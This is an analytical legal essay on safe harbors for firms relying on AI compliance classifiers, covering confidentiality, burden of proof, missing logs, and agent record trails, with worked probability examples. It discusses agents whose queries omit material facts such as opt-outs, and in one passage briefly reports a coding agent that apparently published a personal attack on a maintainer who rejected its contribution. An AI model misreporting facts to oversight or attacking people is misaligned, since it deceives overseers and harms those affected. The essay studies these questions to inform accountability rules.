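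All three disputes concerned people preparing for litigation, so they are weak evidence of how a court would treat a routine query about a mailing. A retailer might have a poor case for keeping such a query secret, since no lawyer takes part in it. The retailer would also be relying on the classifier's verdict in its defense, and in US law a client who relies on a lawyer's advice as a defense generally has to disclose the related communications.

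In *Legal Advice about Contemplated Acts* (1988), the legal economist Steven Shavell explains that people seek advice when it is worth more to them than it costs, and that confidentiality can make it worth more. Whether society benefits depends on how they use the advice. Confidential queries are valuable if they lead the retailer to remove the 1,200 people from its list, but harmful if it only learns which facts to hide.

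Confidentiality may not be enough to make firms ask. Yehonatan Givati, in *Resolving Legal Uncertainty* (2009), argues that US taxpayers have strategic reasons to avoid advance rulings. A taxpayer who doesn't ask might never face an audit, and an auditor might miss the issue. The same calculation can apply to a mailing. Suppose the retailer expects to earn $10,000 from it but thinks there is a 30% chance that it is illegal. The fine would be $120,000, and auditors catch 4% of illegal mailings. If the retailer sends the email without asking, its expected profit is

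$10,000 − 0.3 × 0.04 × $120,000 = $8,560

If the retailer asks a perfectly accurate classifier and obeys the verdict, it sends the email only 70% of the time and earns $7,000 on average. A retailer that cares only about profit will not ask, even if its query stays secret. Asking is worthwhile only if the fine exceeds $250,000, the same threshold as for hiding a fact, because in both cases the retailer gives up $10,000 to avoid a 4% chance of being fined. Better enforcement would therefore do more than secrecy to persuade such a firm to ask. Secrecy matters more to firms that want to obey the law but worry about leaving a damaging record.

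### Redaction and limits on use

To protect secrets, it is better to encrypt queries and restrict who can open them than to redact them, because an auditor can't tell whether a query is complete without reading it. If the retailer claimed protection for the mailing, it would have to open the relevant entries, including earlier refusals. As a condition of the safe harbor, auditors bound to secrecy could also open a sample of the queries that principals had relied on. Other entries would stay closed unless a court ordered otherwise.

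Once nobody can bring a claim, the operator can destroy the text and keep the hashes. *aiAuthZ* does this by clearing the encrypted contents of old entries without deleting the entries. The hash chain remains intact because it covers hashes of the contents, not the encrypted text. This would also help with requests to erase personal data, though a customer's request might arrive while the retailer still needs the recipient list as evidence.

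The law could also limit how authorities use a query. If the retailer asks about a mailing, gets a refusal and abandons the plan, authorities should not be able to use the query as evidence against it. This protection should end if the retailer goes ahead after the refusal. Otherwise, the retailer could ask candidly, ignore the answer and keep the best evidence of what it knew out of court.

Such a limit should cover the query but not the facts in it. If it also covered everything investigators learned from the query, a retailer could submit a full account of its past violations and then argue that any later investigation had started from that account. Investigators should still be able to obtain the opt-out list and the mail service's records, even if the agent described them to a classifier.

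## Who must prove that the query was faithful

Suppose a customer who opted out by phone receives the retailer's email and sues. The retailer answers that the classifier approved the mailing, and the customer replies that the agent never told the classifier about the phone opt-outs. If neither side has conclusive evidence, the result depends on which side has the burden of proof.

"Burden of proof" covers two rules. The burden of production determines who must come forward with evidence about a disputed fact, and the burden of persuasion determines who loses if the court remains unconvinced after hearing all the evidence. A standard of proof sets how convinced the court must be. Most civil cases use a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. US courts often apply a stricter standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, to allegations such as fraud, and prosecutors must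 prove crimes beyond a reasonable doubt. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, treat each standard as a probability that the court's belief must exceed, which is 50% for a preponderance. The other two standards have no agreed numbers, but 75% and 95% can serve as illustrations.

The burden of proving that the query was faithful affects only the safe harbor. The customer must still prove that the email was illegal, so a retailer that can't show its query was faithful is no worse off than one that never queried the classifier.

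### How existing rules divide the burden

The *Model Penal Code*, a template for US state criminal laws, excuses a defendant who reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that later turned out to be wrong. The statement may be a statute, a court decision, a grant of permission, or an interpretation by the body responsible for the law. The defendant must prove the defense by a preponderance of the evidence. The New Hampshire Revised Statutes (1971) use the same standard, while the New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Ignorance or mistake* (2024) requires clear and convincing evidence. According to the official commentary in the Hawaii Revised Statutes, a person who relies on such a statement is acting as a law-abiding person would, and discouraging this would serve no purpose.

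A verdict from a regulator's own classifier might count as an official interpretation, but one from a private company's classifier probably would not. The defense also covers only mistakes about the law. If the agent hid the opt-outs, "permitted" may have been the right answer for the mailing it described, in which case there was no legal mistake for the defense to cover.

A related US defense, entrapment by estoppel, protects people whom an official wrongly told that their conduct was legal. Despite the name, the official need not have meant to trap anyone. The Ninth Circuit's *5.4 Entrapment by Estoppel Defense*, a model jury instruction from a federal appeals court, requires the defendant to prove five things:

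1. The official had authority to give the advice.
2. The official knew "all the relevant historical facts".
3. The official affirmatively told the defendant that the conduct was permissible.
4. The defendant relied on this.
5. The reliance was reasonable.

The defendant has to prove compliance with the requirement about facts, which is close to a requirement of completeness. *Entrapment by Estoppel* (2010) reports that federal courts have set the standard of proof at a preponderance of the evidence. The commentary on the jury instruction, however, notes that no Ninth Circuit decision clearly settles the burden, and it borrows the standard from a similar defense.

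Two rulings in that commentary are relevant to classifiers. In 1987 the court held that buyers could rely on licensed firearms dealers who knew the relevant facts, because the government had made the dealers its agents for giving information about gun purchases. A private classifier with a government license might qualify in the same way. In a 2018 case about a marijuana dispensary, an official had said it was up to cities and counties to decide how to handle the matter, and the court found this too vague to count as permission. A classifier's answer of "probably fine" might also be too vague.

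Advice of counsel, by contrast, is not a separate defense, according to the Ninth Circuit's *4.11 Advice of Counsel*, so the government still has to prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt. A defendant who told a lawyer all the material facts and followed the advice in good faith may not have had the unlawful intent that some crimes require.

William Scully's case shows how a defendant can have the burden of production while the prosecution has the burden of persuasion. A jury convicted Scully of fraud and of distributing unapproved drugs after the trial judge excluded evidence about his second lawyer's advice, and he received a 60-month sentence. Judge Lynch (2017), writing for the federal appeals court in New York, vacated the conviction because the jury should have heard that evidence. The FDA Law Blog's *Jury Was Entitled to Hear Advice-of-(Second)-Counsel Defense* explains that the court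 also held that the jury instruction wrongly made Scully prove the advice-of-counsel defense. A defendant needs some evidence of each required fact before the jury may consider the defense, but the prosecution then has the burden of persuasion. Lynch preferred that judges not mention a "burden of production" to juries, in case it confused them about which side had to persuade them.

The burden of proof differs between the two defenses mostly because a defendant who claims advice of counsel is denying part of the crime, which the prosecution has to prove anyway, while one who claims reliance on an official concedes the crime and asks for an exception. A safe harbor is also an exception, so if lawmakers didn't specify who bears the burden, a court would probably put it on the principal.

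A safe harbor could instead follow the US foreign-bribery rules, which let a company describe a planned transaction and ask the Attorney General whether it conforms to current enforcement policy. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumption* (1992), a favorable opinion creates a presumption that the conduct specified in the request is lawful under the bribery provisions. A preponderance of the evidence can rebut that presumption. The court weighs all relevant factors, including whether the company gave accurate and complete information and stayed within the conduct it had specified.

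Those factors match the three conditions for a faithful description. The rule doesn't specify who must prove an omission, but presumably the government must, since it is trying to rebut the presumption. Companies seldom use the procedure, so it is hard to know how well this works. Shirley (2022), in *The Essentials You Need to Know About FCPA Opinion Procedure Releases*, counted only two opinions in seven years.

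### Arguments for burdening each side

The main argument for placing the burden of proof on the principal is that it has the facts. The retailer controls the opt-out list, chose the agent and can question the marketing manager. Hay and Spier find the same reasoning behind several existing rules. US taxpayers usually bear the burden in tax court because they know their own finances. A warehouse that returns damaged goods has to show that it was not careless. A debtor who claims to have paid must prove it, since producing a receipt is easier than proving that no payment arrived.

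The enforcer, meaning the regulator or private person who brings the claim, can reply that it should bear the burden of proof only if it can see the records. The retailer would say that court-ordered disclosure already allows this. But disclosure is expensive when only the retailer knows which files matter, because the enforcer may search thousands and find nothing.

The main argument for putting the burden of proof on the enforcer is that the retailer would otherwise have to prove a negative. It would have to show that the query omitted nothing in its records, or known to its managers, that could have changed the verdict. The enforcer needs to find only one such omission. Hay and Spier also point out that if defendants bear the burden, some people will bring weak claims in the hope of a settlement, because settling can be cheaper for a defendant than proving innocence.

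A checklist of required facts would make it easier to prove that the query left out nothing that mattered. The retailer could show that its agent had answered all twelve questions about marketing email correctly, but it would still have trouble proving that no other facts mattered.

Hay and Spier turn the comparison into a formula. In their model, both sides can present the same evidence, and only the side with the burden bothers to do so, when the evidence is favorable. To keep costs low, a court should give the enforcer the burden if

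P(unfaithful) × enforcer's cost of proof < P(faithful) × principal's cost of proof

Suppose 10% of queries are unfaithful. Producing the log would cost the retailer $50, while obtaining it would cost the enforcer $5,000. The left side of the formula is $500 and the right side is $45, so the retailer should produce the log. For omissions, suppose it would cost the enforcer $5,000 to prove that one fact was missing and the retailer $50,000 to prove that none was. The left side is still $500, but the right side is $45,000, so the enforcer should have to prove the omission.

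The model assumes that both parties know what the evidence contains. In a dispute over an agent's query, the enforcer often doesn't know, and a court can't easily tell what the retailer knows. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, analyzes an arbitrator in this position. As in Dye's model of disclosure, a party may be silent because it lacks information rather than because it is hiding bad news, so the arbitrator's best decision depends on how well informed each side is likely to be.

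A simple example shows why. Suppose a court starts with no view on whether the query was faithful. Retailers with faithful queries can prove it 80% of the time, while enforcers can prove that an unfaithful query is unfaithful only 30% of the time. If neither side proves anything, the chance that the query was faithful is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7) = 22%

The retailer's failure to produce proof counts against it because an honest retailer could usually produce some. Now suppose that retailers whose queries were complete can prove it only 10% of the time, and that enforcers, who now have access to the records, find 80% of real omissions. If neither side proves anything, the chance that the query was complete becomes 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 82%. An existing log is like the evidence in the first calculation, since an honest retailer can usually produce it, while proof of completeness is like the evidence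 in the second.

Demougin and Fluet's *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (2007) reaches a similar conclusion about deterring careless behavior. In its model, the burden of producing further evidence tends to fall on the better-informed party. Sanchirico's *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (2008) argues almost the reverse. It finds that when a dispute concerns how one party behaved, that party has the strongest incentive to behave well if the other party bears the burden. Tort law often follows this pattern, since an injured person must prove the defendant's negligence, and the defendant must prove any negligence by the injured person. On this view, the enforcer should have to prove that the retailer's query was unfaithful, even though the retailer knows more.

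The disagreement matters less if the law makes the retailer produce its log and the enforcer prove a specific omission. The first requirement follows Demougin and Fluet, and the second follows Sanchirico.

### What a missing log proves

Suppose the retailer has no log of its query. The loss might be an accident, or the retailer might have deleted an entry that would have hurt its case. To see how much the gap proves, suppose that 90% of queries are faithful, and that logs are missing for 5% of faithful queries and 40% of unfaithful ones. Out of 1,000 queries, 45 faithful ones and 40 unfaithful ones have no log. The chance that a query with a missing log was faithful is therefore

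(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.40) = 0.045 / 0.085 ≈ 53%

The missing log lowers the chance that the query was faithful from 90% to 53%. A retailer with the burden of persuasion would still narrowly win if the standard were a preponderance of the evidence, but would lose if it were clear and convincing evidence. If logs were missing for 46% of unfaithful queries instead of 40%, the retailer would lose under either standard.

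All of these rates are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them.

| Faithful queries overall | Logs missing, faithful | Logs missing, unfaithful | Chance that a query with no log was faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 40% | 53% |
| 90% | 5% | 80% | 36% |
| 90% | 20% | 40% | 82% |
| 98% | 5% | 40% | 86% |
| 70% | 5% | 40% | 23% |

A gap in the records proves little if ordinary software often loses records. Dai and colleagues examined untampered records and found that commands were often missing, though missing commands are probably more common than the loss of a whole entry.

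The 90% may also be the wrong starting point, because only illegal acts need a safe harbor. Suppose the classifier approves all 1,000 plans. It gets the law wrong for 2% of the 900 faithful queries, which leads to 18 illegal acts. Half of the 100 unfaithful queries hide something that makes the act illegal, which leads to 50 more. So only 18 of the 68 illegal acts, or 26%, followed a faithful query. If the log is also missing, the chance that the query was faithful falls to about 4%.

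This change of starting point also affects Hay and Spier's formula. With 74% of the relevant queries unfaithful, the enforcer should have to prove an omission only if doing so costs less than about a third of what the retailer would spend to prove completeness. In the example it costs a tenth as much, so the enforcer should still bear the burden of proof.

Demougin and Fluet argue that courts should ignore such base rates, start from even odds and consider only evidence about the case itself. They discuss a well-known puzzle in which 600 of the 1,000 people at a concert got in without paying and all the ticket stubs are lost. Most people think it wrong to hold a random member of the audience liable just because there is a 60% chance that this person didn't pay. If the court starts from even odds and the log is missing, the chance that the query was faithful is 11%.

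The same missing log can therefore lead to a probability of 53%, 11% or 4%, depending on the court's starting assumption. A probability that varies this much is a poor basis for a rule that firms have to plan around. It would be simpler to protect only principals that can produce the log or equally reliable evidence of what the agent asked.

If a retailer loses protection whenever the log is missing, it gains nothing by deleting the log of an unfaithful query, which would forfeit protection anyway. Missing logs might then be no more common among unfaithful queries than among faithful ones, so a missing log would not be evidence that the query was unfaithful. The condition would still be necessary, because without it the retailer would again have a reason to delete the log. If the law imposes an extra fine for deliberately false queries, it also needs a fine at least as large for destroying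 logs. Otherwise a retailer could avoid the larger penalty by deleting the evidence.

The condition would rarely harm honest principals. In the example, 45 of the 900 faithful queries have no log, but only about one of those 45 led to an illegal act for which the principal needed protection.

But it would be unfair to penalize the retailer for a log that someone else lost. *Acting with AI* proposes that missing or selective logs should justify an adverse inference against whoever controlled the logging, or shift the burden of proof to them. If the classifier's operator lost the entry, the retailer should be able to rely on its signed receipt and its own copy of the query.

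### Dividing the burden in the email case

A split rule for the retailer's mailing could work as follows:

1. The retailer produces the log of its queries, the mail service's record and a signed declaration. In the declaration, an officer states that the agent had the current opt-out list and that the officer knows of no missing material fact.
2. The court presumes that the query was faithful.
3. The enforcer can rebut the presumption by proving, on a preponderance, that the query contained a specific material error or omission, or that the agent departed from it in a way that mattered.

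This is similar to the foreign-bribery presumption, except that the retailer must produce certain evidence to obtain it.

Suppose the customer who opted out by phone has a record of the call. She can show that she opted out, that she received the email, and that the query did not mention phone opt-outs. This defeats the presumption for the message she received. But neither she nor a regulator acting on her complaint knows about the other 1,199 people.

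The rule would therefore protect careless retailers unless it gave the regulator access to the relevant records. One documented omission should entitle the regulator to compare the whole recipient list with the opt-out list. A retailer that refused to allow the comparison would lose the presumption.

If the phone system never saved her request, the customer has only her own testimony. The retailer can produce a log, a declaration and an opt-out list that doesn't include her. A court could still believe her, especially if other customers described similar calls, but persuading it would probably be harder for her than for a regulator.

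The burden of persuasion matters most when a fact's legal effect is uncertain, as with the 90 people who had asked for fewer emails. If the court thinks their replies were as likely to be material as not, the enforcer has not proved a material omission, and the retailer keeps its protection. If the retailer had the burden, it would lose that protection on the same evidence. For the 1,200 opt-outs, the records would settle the matter whoever had the burden.

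The declaration is the part most likely to become a formality, because an officer who signs hundreds of them may stop checking whether the list is current. A penalty for signing without caring whether the declaration is true would help, though an enforcer would have to prove the officer's state of mind. Clear and convincing evidence would be a sensible standard for proving that, and for proving that the retailer deliberately concealed something, since both charges are close to accusations of fraud.

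A consumer who uses a shopping agent may be unable to produce any of these records. The company that supplies the agent usually controls the logging, so the law could require it to produce the log and take responsibility for any gaps.

### When nobody can reconstruct the agent's steps

Agents often leave messy records. *Acting with AI* discusses a coding agent that reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. The evidence in such a case might include configuration files, scheduled tasks, draft posts, the operator's prompts and records of switches between models. A retailer's campaign agent could leave similar records if it split a mailing among five other agents.

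For the mailing, a court could ignore most of this trail. If it has the logged query, the mail service's record of recipients and the retailer's saved opt-out list, it can compare them without knowing which agent dropped the opt-outs. It would need the intermediate steps only to decide whether someone had hidden the opt-outs on purpose.

The split rule is harder to apply when no record connects a query to an act. Suppose a freight agent submits twelve queries about shipping lithium batteries and then delegates the booking to other companies' agents. The batteries end up on a passenger plane, where they are not allowed. The shipper believes that the seventh query covered the shipment and that a carrier's agent later moved it to a different plane. The regulator believes no query covered it, and neither side can prove its account.

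A court does not have to choose between them. In *Rhesa Shipping v Edmunds*, a 1985 English case about a ship lost at sea, the trial judge found the owners' explanation extremely improbable but accepted it because the insurers' explanation seemed even less likely. The House of Lords held that the judge could have found that the owners had not proved their case. As the Legal Action Group explains, a tribunal need only decide whether the party with the burden of proof has met it. The shipper has the burden of connecting a query to the act, so it would lose the safe harbor. The regulator would still have to prove that the shipper was legally responsible for the batteries.

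This is harsh on a shipper that kept good records when the carrier's agent did not. The law could soften it by protecting the part of the chain that the shipper can document. If the shipper's seventh query accurately described the packaging, and warehouse photographs show the batteries packed that way, the shipper could keep its protection against a claim about the packaging but lose it for the choice of plane.

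Giving the shipper the benefit of the doubt for the whole chain would be a mistake, because companies could then improve their legal position by passing work through more agents and keeping fewer records. A shipper can avoid much of the problem by delegating only to agents that will attach the query's reference number to the booking.
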